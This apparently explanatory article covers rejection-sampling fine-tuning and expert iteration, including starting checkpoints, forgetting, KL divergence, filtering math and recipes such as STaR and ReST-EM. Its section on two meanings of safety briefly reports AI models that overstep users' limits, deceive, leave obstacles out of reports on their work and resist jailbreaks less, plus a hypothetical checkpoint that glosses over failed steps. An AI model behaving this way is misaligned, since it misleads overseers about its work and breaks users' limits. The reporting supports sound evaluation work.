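# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and expert iteration: starting a new training round from an RL checkpoint or from the reference model

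## The choice at the start of a new training round

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), developers sample many answers from a language model, discard those that fail a filter, and fine-tune the model on the rest. Expert iteration repeats this procedure, with each round sampling from the newest version of the model. Many models that enter such a round have already been through reinforcement learning (RL), so developers must choose which weights to start from. They can continue from the weights that RL produced, or return to an earlier version of the model and train that instead, possibly on answers that the RL-trained version generated.

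*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, describes a case where the choice of starting checkpoint matters a lot. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba that had already gone through RL, on those documents. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on IF-eval, a benchmark that checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, fell from 85% to 45%. When the company replaced 30% of the documents with ordinary chat answers, the model scored 79% on IF-eval and 36% on the document questions, but no mixture restored the original IF-eval score.

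The company could instead have started from Qwen3-8B-Base, the version from before the RL. That model has far less instruction-following ability to lose, but the company would then have to train it to follow instructions.

### From base model to RL checkpoint

Qwen3-8B began with pretraining, which adjusts a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text more readily than it answers questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name and then continues with unrelated dates and web clutter.

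Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next in most recipes. Developers supply prompts together with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write this as minimising the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. The symbol π stands for the policy, which is simply the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. (The company documents in the opening case were plain text with no prompts attached, but the token-by-token update is the same.)

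In RL, the model samples its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences, or from a verifier, a program that checks an answer using a known result, a test suite or a proof checker. GRPO, a common RL method, scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt.

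A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training, and an RL checkpoint is one saved after a stage of RL. The reference model is the fixed earlier checkpoint to which a new round can return, either the pretrained base model or the SFT model from which RL began. Restarting from the SFT model is quite different from restarting from the base model because the SFT model already follows instructions. Within RL, "reference model" also has a narrower meaning, the fixed model that the policy should stay close to. Lambert notes that this model is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be a previous RL checkpoint.

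Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the model had before a round and that the round was not training. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measure it as a drop in accuracy, averaged over M tasks outside the training target:

$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\mathcal{A}(\pi_{\text{before}}, T_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_{\text{after}}, T_j)\right]$$

Here 𝒜 is accuracy and T_j is the j-th of those tasks. In the Thinking Machines case, IF-eval is the only such task, and training on documents alone lowered accuracy on it by 40 points.

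Researchers disagree about what causes the forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) says the risk is highest when SFT follows RL, and hypothesizes that SFT's much larger updates overwrite what the model learned through RL. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, attribute much of the reported forgetting to learning rates and batch sizes tuned only for the new task.

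### How far apart two versions of a model are

The usual measure of the distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A (right) and B (wrong). The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after RL the checkpoint gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the checkpoint from the reference model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two policies were identical.

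The divergence depends on which model comes first. With the reference model as P, the same two policies give about 0.51. Lambert explains that when the new model comes first, the divergence grows large if the new model gives high probability to answers that were improbable under the reference model. When the reference model comes first, it grows large if the new model gives very low probability to answers that were likely under the reference model.

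RL developers often penalize the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Jiang and colleagues write the result as r(x, y) − β KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the reference model. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0 in the example, moving from the reference model to the checkpoint raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.037, which barely restrains the policy here. With β at 2, the penalty would be 0.74, more than the 0.4 gain in expected reward.

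### On-policy and off-policy data

Data is on-policy when the answers come from the same version of the model that trains on them. All other data is off-policy, whether it comes from people, an unrelated model, or an older or newer version of the same model. Definitions in the literature tend to be looser. Thinking Machines, for example, contrasts samples from the model itself with target outputs from an external source, and readers can easily take "itself" to include every checkpoint with the same name.

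The RL checkpoint's answers are off-policy for the reference model, even though the two models share an architecture, a vocabulary and a training history up to the start of RL. In the example, 100 answers from the checkpoint would include about 90 As and 10 Bs, while the reference model would have written about 50 of each.

The mismatch also changes how much an SFT update raises the target token's score. The increase is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If answer A is one token long, 1 − p is 0.5 for the reference model and 0.1 for the checkpoint, so the increase is five times as large for the reference model. Small differences in token probability compound over longer answers. If the reference model gives every token of a 100-token answer nine tenths of the probability that the checkpoint gives it, the whole answer is about 38,000 times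 less probable under the reference model.

Some evidence suggests that answers from a related model are not a full substitute for answers from the model being trained. Thinking Machines mixed its documents with chat answers from Qwen3-8B, the model it was training. It also tried answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, but these preserved chat ability less well. A larger model is not an earlier checkpoint, so the comparison is loose, but it supports the same conclusion as the arithmetic.

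On-policy data also becomes off-policy during training. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, and the gap widens with every step until new answers are sampled. Thinking Machines tested an extreme case by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered samples. IF-eval fell at every practical learning rate, even though such training should change nothing in expectation because the data matches the policy exactly. The company proposes that each finite batch differs slightly from the true distribution, so each update moves the model a little and the rest of the dataset becomes off-policy.

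Filtering adds a further, deliberate shift. If 90% of the policy's samples are A and the filter keeps only those, the remaining samples are 100% A.

### Six ways to run the round

Each new round requires two separate decisions, where the training answers come from and which weights to start training from. With three sources of answers and two starting points, there are six combinations.

| Source of the answers | Training updates the reference model | Training updates the RL checkpoint |
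|---|---|---|
| Outside data (people or an unrelated model) | Off-policy; the RL stage contributes nothing | Off-policy; what RL taught lasts only if the updates spare it |
| The reference model | On-policy at the first step | Off-policy; draws the checkpoint back towards its state before RL |
| The RL checkpoint | Off-policy; the results of RL pass to the older weights as text | On-policy at the first step |

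The term "self-training" fits any of the four cells in the lower two rows, but only two of those are on-policy. Well-known recipes also fall in different cells. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 by sampling answers from an RL checkpoint and fine-tuning the pretrained base model on them, which is the bottom-left cell. Meta sampled from its newest chat model in successive rounds when it trained Llama 2. Both recipes train on the latest model's answers, but a result about one may not apply to the other.

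Experiments on forgetting mostly vary the data and hold the starting weights fixed. Chen and colleagues compare SFT on answers from a larger model (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct), on correct answers that the initial model generated before training, and on answers sampled afresh at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training prompts). All three runs start from the same initial model. The comparison is therefore informative about the source and freshness of the answers, but it doesn't directly test whether a new round should restart from the reference model.

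Restarting can also hide the loss of what RL taught. Chen et al. and Joshi et al. both compare the trained model with the weights from which its training began. That baseline is right for a team that continues from its RL checkpoint, but misleading for one that restarts from the base model. The base model may lack most of what RL taught, so a new model that also lacks it would show no drop, even though users of the RL checkpoint would notice the loss at once. A fair comparison of continuing and restarting has to measure both results against the RL checkpoint.

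An earlier checkpoint can also act as a teacher, an option the grid leaves out. The model in training samples the answers, so they are always on-policy, and the earlier checkpoint grades them token by token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) calls this arrangement the earlier teacher.

### Two meanings of "safe"

A team that asks whether a new training round is safe may be asking whether the model keeps its earlier abilities, or whether unwanted behaviour, such as deception or acting without permission, does not increase. A round can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

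OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal tests found unwanted behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a model that had become better at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before it finished them, but worse at staying within users' limits and less reliable when explaining what it had done. A benchmark that tested only earlier abilities could have missed this regression. OpenAI had not yet found the cause, so nobody can attribute the regression to a particular stage of training or choice of starting weights. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model for future versions and use RL that rewards the correct behaviour.

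*Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that SFT on safety data frequently lowers reasoning models' scores on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and AIME (competition mathematics), even when safety improves. The size of the loss depends on the data. One safety dataset, STAR-1, left AIME scores largely intact but noticeably lowered GPQA-Diamond scores, while two others, SafeChain and R2D-R1, left reasoning far below the original model's level. The benefit also varies by model, as safety SFT helped a distilled 7B model from DeepSeek a good deal but did almost nothing for a small Granite model.

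Refusing harmful requests falls between the two meanings. It is a safety behaviour, but earlier training also taught it, so a later round can erase it like any other skill. Chen et al. and Joshi et al. both track refusal and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions), among other abilities. However, an average can hide a drop in refusals. Joshi et al. track nine categories, so a 27-point fall in refusals alone would lower a nine-way average by three points.

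Such a suite does not test for some other bad behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted and annotated in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports regressions in jailbreak resistance. It also reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. A retention suite that includes jailbreak prompts could catch the regression in resistance, but finding the omissions requires a test that compares the model's report with what it did.

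The choice of starting weights and the source of the training answers affect which bad habits carry over, as well as which skills. Suppose the RL checkpoint has learned to gloss over failed steps. Continuing from the checkpoint keeps that habit in the weights. Restarting from a reference model without the habit removes it, but the model can learn it again if the checkpoint generates the training answers and the filter checks only final results.

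### Three views of how to run the round

Some developers would restart every round from the reference model and carry over only filtered answers, so that side effects of earlier training do not build up in the weights. Others would continue training the latest checkpoint on its own filtered answers. They argue that its weights already hold what the model learned in earlier rounds, and that its own answers should disturb those weights least. A third group thinks SFT on a stored set of answers is the wrong method for a model that has been through RL, and would instead use more RL or distillation on freshly sampled answers.

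## How sampling, filtering and fine-tuning works

Developers who restart from the reference model and developers who continue from the RL checkpoint follow much the same procedure. They differ mainly in which weights they fine-tune near the end of it. One round has these steps:

1. Choose the prompts and a filter that suits them, such as a verifier for mathematics problems or a reward model for open-ended requests.
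2. Sample K answers to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score every answer.
4. Select the answers to keep. Common rules are to keep every correct answer, the best of the K, or every answer that scores above a threshold.
5. Remove near-duplicates, if there are many.
6. Fine-tune on the survivors with the ordinary SFT loss.
7. For expert iteration, return to step 2 and sample from the new model.

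Step 2 needs some randomness, or all K answers would be the same. Developers control this randomness with the temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.7 raises the first to 0.96. Answers sampled at any temperature other than 1 are therefore slightly off-policy. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range, with 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, and warns that too few answers make training noisy or biased.

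The best temperature can also change during training. Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that its chat model, after training on human feedback, did best at 1.2 to 1.3 when sampling between 10 and 100 answers. A temperature tuned on an SFT model may therefore be wrong for the RL checkpoint.

For step 4, Lambert suggests training a second model as a control, using answers picked at random from the same pool. If the model trained on reward-selected answers is no better, the reward model or the samples are not providing a useful signal.

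### From tree search to filtered answers

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex, before the method was used on language models. A neural network, the "apprentice", proposed moves instantly, while a tree search, the "expert", simulated thousands of continuations from a position before choosing a move.

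In each round, the apprentice network played games against itself to produce positions, and the expert, a tree search, chose a strong move in each one. The researchers then trained the apprentice to predict the expert's choices. The new apprentice steered the next search towards promising moves, which made the expert stronger. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move. Programs from the MoHex family had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used an independently developed version of the method for Go, and replaced its expert only when the new one beat the old.

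Anthony and colleagues reinitialised the network's weights before retraining at each iteration, instead of continuing from the previous ones. In the basic version, they also discarded the data from earlier iterations. A version that pooled this data and updated more often did substantially better.

Language-model methods such as STaR, RAFT and ReST-EM replace the tree search with repeated sampling and a filter. The "expert" is the same model given K attempts at each problem, with a filter to select the good ones. This expert is weaker than a tree search, which can find strong moves very different from any the apprentice would have played.

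Meta used the name "rejection sampling fine-tuning" in *Llama 2* for one of its two main methods of training on human feedback. A month later, *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) shortened the name to RFT and applied it to a training recipe for mathematics problems. According to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where it means drawing from a simple distribution and accepting or rejecting each draw to approximate a more complicated one.

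Yuan and colleagues started with Meta's LLaMA models and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with written solutions. They trained each model on those solutions with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then sampled 100 new solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.7. They discarded any solution with a wrong final answer or a faulty calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Finally, they fine-tuned the pretrained base model, rather than the SFT model that had generated the new solutions, on the original solutions and the new ones they had kept. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.9% with SFT alone to 41.7%.

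Yuan and colleagues therefore restarted from the base model. Other implementations continue from the current model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a loop that fine-tunes the current model on the best of 32 answers and then samples again. It also describes training the starting checkpoint on the winning answers collected during the loop. *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open-source training library, keeps the highest-scoring answer and fine-tunes the current model.

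In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3.5 models on web-style search questions, mathematics and chess puzzles. They kept every run that a verifier accepted and copied the updated weights to the sampling machines before collecting more runs.

| Recipe | Answers per prompt | What the filter keeps | When new sampling happens | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 100 | Correct solutions, one per distinct list of equations | Never; one round only | Pretrained base model |
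| *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* | 32 | The highest-scoring answer | After each batch of 2,048 prompts | Current model |
| Kim and colleagues | 8 | Every accepted run | After each batch of prompts | Current model |

### What a pass-or-fail filter does

Take one prompt x, and let C be the set of answers that the filter accepts. The pass rate p is the total probability that the policy π gives to those answers:

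$$p = \sum_{y \in C} \pi(y|x)$$

If the filter keeps every accepted answer and nothing else, the survivors follow a new distribution q:

$$q(y|x) = \begin{cases} \pi(y|x)/p & \text{if } y \in C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the policy conditioned on passing. Every accepted answer becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/p, so the KL divergence of the survivors from the policy is easy to work out:

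$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_{y \in C} q(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)/p}{\pi(y|x)} = -\log p$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.11 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, 0.69 for a pass rate of 0.5, and 3.0 for a pass rate of 0.05. Matching the filtered samples therefore requires little change on prompts where the model already succeeds and a lot on prompts where it mostly fails.

The filter also does not change the relative proportions of the answers it accepts. If the policy is three times as likely to write a sound solution as to reach the right number through two errors that cancel, a filter that checks only the number accepts both kinds in the same three-to-one ratio.

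No other distribution over accepted answers is closer to the policy in this sense. For any distribution r that puts all its probability on C,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,\pi) = D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,q) - \log p$$

and the first term on the right is zero only when r equals q. Removing duplicates is one way to move away from q. Suppose one solution makes up 80% of the survivors and another makes up 20%. After deduplication each counts once, which adds 0.22 to the divergence.

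SFT then trains the model to imitate the answers that passed the filter. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that training only on positively rewarded answers amounts to minimising the cross-entropy between the filtered distribution and the model, and that training is stable because this objective has an upper limit on how well the model can do. The same limit means that once the model matches the filtered distribution, it needs new samples or new prompts to improve further.

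### How this relates to the policy gradient

The gradient of a quantity is the direction of weight change that raises it fastest. RL follows the policy gradient, which is the gradient of expected reward. When a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, expected reward is the pass rate p, so the policy gradient is ∇p.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that SFT on fresh survivors follows the gradient of log p. The argument takes one line:

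$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \frac{\sum_{y \in C}\pi(y|x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)}{p} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

The first step uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, and the second applies the same rule to each π(y|x) in the sum. The result is the average SFT gradient over the samples that pass the filter. For a single prompt, the filtered SFT gradient therefore points in the same direction as the policy gradient but is larger by a factor of 1/p, which is 1.1 at a pass rate of 0.9 and 20 at a pass rate of 0.05.

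The factor of 1/p assumes that developers keep sampling until they have some survivors. Suppose instead that they draw K samples, average the gradient over whichever ones pass, and skip the prompt if none do. Differentiating the objective that Davis and Recht give for this case turns the factor into

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^K}{p}$$

The numerator is the chance that at least one answer passes. At a pass rate of 0.05, the factor is 19.9 with 100 samples but only 6.7 with eight, because about two-thirds of the time none of the eight answers passes.

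If developers keep every survivor and weight them all equally, the 1/p factor cancels, because a prompt with pass rate p contributes about pK survivors. This leaves the plain policy gradient, as in the classic REINFORCE algorithm. The selection rule in step 4 therefore determines whether training maximises the average pass rate, by keeping every survivor, or the average logarithm of the pass rate, by giving each prompt equal weight.

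GRPO implies another weighting. In an idealised version, its factor is 1/√(p(1−p)), which gives 3.3, 2.0 and 4.6 at pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these weightings over the plain average. With a single prompt, all the weightings describe the same problem, and a flexible enough model would reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt with any of them. Real models have limited training and share parameters across prompts, so the choice can affect what they learn first, but Davis and Recht concede that the practical effects are hard to guess.

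### When the samples go stale

The SFT gradient matches the policy gradient exactly only while the answers are sampled from the policy being trained. Once the policy has changed since sampling, the average SFT gradient over the answers that passed the filter generally no longer equals ∇ log p, where p is the probability that the current policy's answer passes.

Training on samples from an older policy can make a correct answer less likely. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A₁ and A₂, and a wrong one, B. The policy that generated the data gave them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so after filtering out B, 60% of the stored samples are A₁ and 40% are A₂. Updates on other prompts then move the policy to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If this policy generated new samples, 75% of the correct ones would be A₂, and training on them would raise the probability of A₂ above 0.6. Training on the stored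 samples instead lowers it towards 0.4.

(If only one exact text counted as correct, every survivor would be that text and its age wouldn't matter. Written solutions to a problem nearly always come in more than one correct version.)

Stale data still has some value. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, proves that SFT on a fixed filtered dataset maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. Let u be the probability of an answer under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The expected reward of the current policy is the average of u over the accepted answers in the old samples, counting rejected ones as zero. The proof replaces u with 1 + log u, which is never larger:

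$$p_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[u\,\mathbf{1}(y \in C)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[(1 + \log u)\,\mathbf{1}(y \in C)\right]$$

Here **1**(y ∈ C) is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the log-probability of the accepted answers, which SFT maximises.

At the start of training, u and 1 + log u both equal 1. When an answer has become five times as likely as it was at sampling, u is 5 but 1 + log u is about 2.6. SFT keeps raising the lower bound on the pass rate, but the bound becomes looser as u moves away from 1.

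One remedy is to multiply each stored answer's gradient by u, which restores the exact policy gradient on average, but these weights can become extreme for long answers. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a version of this method from Qin and Springenberg and runs it with weights clipped to between 0.2 and 1.8. Clipping makes training steadier but reintroduces some of the error. The other remedy is to sample again, as Kim and colleagues do after every batch. They still take several gradient steps per batch, so their data is slightly stale by the last step.

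### Best of K

Reward models give graded scores instead of a pass or a fail, and developers who use them often keep the best of K answers. Many papers give the KL divergence of the winning answers from the policy as

$$\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

The formula above comes from ranking every possible answer by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, spaced so that a single sample is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of K samples then lands at position u with density K·u^(K−1), and the formula gives the divergence between that density and a uniform one.

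Answers are discrete, though. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound rather than an equality, assuming a finite number of possible answers, no two with the same reward. The formula is nearly exact if K²δ is much smaller than 1, where δ is an upper limit on the probability of any one answer, in which case the K samples rarely include the same text twice.

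The formula assumes that sampled answers have distinct rewards, which is plausible for long answers but not for short ones. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 2.5 at K = 32 and keeps growing with K. A pass-or-fail verifier breaks the assumption altogether because every passing answer gets the same reward. With an unlimited supply of passing answers, the divergence is −log p, where p is the probability that a sampled answer passes.

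The bound depends only on K, so developers can limit the shift before they see any rewards. Increasing K also has diminishing returns. Beirami and colleagues show that the best-of-K answer beats an ordinary sample at most K/(K+1) of the time. Going from K = 4 to K = 32 raises that ceiling from 80% to 97%, while the bound on the divergence rises from 0.64 to 2.5. Both figures describe the selected answers to the sampled prompts. SFT on those answers may move the model by a different amount, including on prompts that nobody sampled.

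A best-of-K rule selects an answer for every prompt, even when all K answers to a hard prompt are wrong. The highest-scoring wrong answer then becomes training data unless a score threshold removes it.

### Which prompts get the most training

The selection method determines which answers enter the dataset and how often each prompt appears. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Keeping the best answer per prompt gives each prompt one training example. Keeping the five highest-scoring answers overall gives the third prompt two examples, which scored 0.9 and 0.7, and the fifth prompt none, because its best answer scored 0.6. In his lecture, Lambert warns that the overall ranking can favour easy prompts.

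Keeping every correct answer does the same. Suppose developers sample 100 answers to each of three prompts, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05. The table compares keeping every correct answer with keeping one per prompt. "Share of first update" is calculated assuming that each prompt has one correct answer, a single token long, so each kept copy raises that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the pass rate.

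| Pass rate | Expected survivors | Share of data, all kept | Share of first update, all kept | Share of data, one kept | Share of first update, one kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 62% | 23% | 33% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 34% | 65% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 3% | 12% | 33% | 61% |

When developers keep every sample that passes the filter, easy prompts fill most of the dataset with answers the model already gives nine times in ten. Training on each of these answers changes the weights little, so easy prompts influence the update less than their share of the data suggests, and prompts of medium difficulty influence it most. When developers keep only one passing sample per prompt, hard prompts have the most influence.

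The shares are equal only if at least one sampled answer to the hard prompt is correct. Otherwise, the prompt drops out of the round, which has a 0.6% chance of happening with 100 samples and a 66% chance with eight.

Deduplication changes the weights again. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, LLaMA-7B produced 53 correct solutions out of 100 for each problem, of which 5.25 had distinct lists of equations. LLaMA-33B produced more correct solutions (89) but fewer distinct ones (2.78), because it had overfitted the training problems. RFT left the 33B model's accuracy almost unchanged (54.5%, against 54.6% with SFT alone), while the smaller models gained 5 to 6 points. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.0 gave the 33B model 4.77 distinct solutions per problem. Keeping the duplicates made little difference to accuracy but lengthened training.

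An answer's weight in fine-tuning can also depend on its length. Kim and colleagues average the loss over all the tokens the model generated, leaving out prompts and tool results, so a retained answer with 2,000 such tokens counts twice as much as one with 1,000.

### Why a filter cannot supply missing answers

The filter can only keep answers that the policy wrote, so a problem the policy never solves contributes nothing, however good the filter is. Davis and Recht argue that the same limit applies to RL, where no refinement of the policy gradient helps if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers. In practice, a very low pass rate is almost as bad as zero. At a pass rate of 0.001, a batch of 100 samples contains no correct answer about 90% of the time.

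Fine-tuning a model on problems it can solve may also raise its pass rate on problems it could not solve before. In the next round, some of its samples for those problems can then pass the filter and be used for training. Expert iteration relies on this generalisation during fine-tuning, but the filter does not guarantee it.

Before training, developers can roughly estimate how much selection could help. *Llama 2* treats the gap between the highest and the median reward among a prompt's samples as the potential gain from rejection sampling. If all the samples score about the same, there is little to gain from picking the best one.

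Developers can also collect solutions from several models. Yuan and colleagues combined solutions from four models, which gave 12.84 distinct solutions per problem. LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% with the combined set, compared with 41.7% when it used only its own SFT version's solutions. The drawback is that some of the training data no longer comes from the policy being trained.

SFT on uncurated outside data neither samples answers from the current model nor filters them. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the RL and SFT gradients. The RL gradient averages over answers sampled from the current policy, with each answer's contribution multiplied by a reward. The ordinary SFT gradient averages over a fixed set of demonstrations, and each counts in full regardless of its quality or how likely the model was to produce it.

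Davis and Recht point out that ordinary SFT on one demonstration is equivalent to sampling from the model until it writes exactly that text, then training on it. The demonstration acts as a filter that accepts only one answer. If the model gives each token of a 100-token demonstration a probability of 0.8, the filter's pass rate p is about two in ten billion, and −log p is about 22. For a verifier that accepts one answer in twenty, −log p is 3.0.

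The comparison makes self-training look slightly better than it is. A model that trains for many epochs on a single stored answer that passed the filter may memorise its exact text, as it would a demonstration. The figure of −log p describes the whole distribution of passing answers, so it is a fair guide only when the dataset contains enough of them or new ones keep being added. It also measures distance only from the policy that wrote the answers. Developers who fine-tune the reference model on the RL checkpoint's passing answers also have to cover the distance between those two models.

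### Filtering single steps of agent runs

An agent trying to fix a software bug may take dozens of steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. A filter on the final result accepts or rejects the whole run. In SWE-smith, a dataset of about 25,000 such runs, 61% end without a fix, and ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) discards all of those.

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tried to recover the useful parts of failed runs. They labelled 20 runs by hand and found that no more than 24% of the steps were mistakes, even in failed runs. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet judge every step of 5,000 failed runs as good, unnecessary or harmful, without telling it whether the run had succeeded. In training, they set the loss to zero on harmful steps but left those steps in the context. This trains the model to recover from errors without training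 it to make them.

Slinko and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the student model and evaluated each trained model seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs, every step | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs, every step | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful runs only (RFT) | 30.9% |
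| All 10,000 runs, harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the runs, with or without filtering. Training on failures alone took the model from 7.0% to 28.5%, and filtering by result or by step added only a few points. Step-level filtering beat RFT by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), a modest gain given that two training runs with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. To allow for this variation, the researchers repeated training on the failed runs alone, and masking still helped by 1.1 points.

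The critic was not very accurate. It flagged 28% of the harmful steps in a hand-labelled set of 444, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. Also masking the flagged steps in the successful runs lowered the result to 29.4%.

All the runs came from a stronger teacher model, so the training was off-policy despite the name. The same masking would work on a model's own failed runs, but the experiment does not show how much it would help there.

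## The case for restarting from the reference model

Developers who restart each round from the reference model worry that continuing from the latest checkpoint would harm the model in three ways. A model that trains on the same problems every round may overfit, improving on those problems but not on new ones. Its answers may narrow to a few forms. It may also lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, which can decline during long training.

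Restarting from the reference model discards the weights that carry this damage. Suppose each round of fine-tuning lowers a model's score by one point on tasks outside the training target, and that the losses add up. After five rounds, a model that continued from each checkpoint has lost five points, while a model that restarted each time has lost one, because only the last round changed its weights. The restarted model still gets what was learned in earlier rounds through the text it is trained on.

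Restarting from the reference model works only if the samples that pass the filter reflect most of what the model learned in earlier training, but not the damage that training caused.

### STaR and ReST-EM

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) taught GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning before answering. In each round, they kept the reasoning that ended in a correct answer and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on it. They explain briefly that they restarted from that model to avoid overfitting.

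Under STaR's default schedule, the first round lasts 40 training steps and each later round is 20% longer. Each restart discards the training from earlier rounds, so the model produced by round 16 has had about 620 steps, compared with about 3,500 if it had continued through all 16 rounds. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, while a model trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning reached 76.3%. This comparison supports training on written reasoning, but it doesn't show whether continuing from the previous checkpoint would have done worse.

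Zelikman and colleagues also found that the model eventually stopped solving new training problems as the loop repeated. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint on each problem it had failed, kept the reasoning it then wrote, and deleted the hint before training.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 models from the pretrained base model in every round, to limit drift away from it and so limit overfitting to the task. Their method, ReST-EM, sampled 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 to each problem in APPS, a set of programming exercises. They kept at most ten solutions per problem for fine-tuning so that easy problems would not dominate.

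An earlier method, ReST, had continued from the previous round's model, so Singh and colleagues tested both continuing and restarting on PaLM 2-S*, a version for code. The two did about equally well on APPS, the target task, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data. The weaker transfer from continuing fits the argument for restarting. HumanEval is still a programming test, though, so the experiment doesn't show how the two compare on writing or instruction-following.

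Because ReST-EM resets the weights, a better policy can help the next round only through the answers it generates. To test whether those answers are more useful than extra answers from the base model, Singh and colleagues sampled three times as many MATH solutions from the base PaLM 2-L model and trained on them in a single round. This gave 40.3% accuracy, compared with 41.0% and 41.9% for the ordinary second and third rounds. Answers from an improved policy therefore seem slightly more useful, but the gap is under two points. Singh and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning results vary between runs, and they did not have the resources to repeat them.

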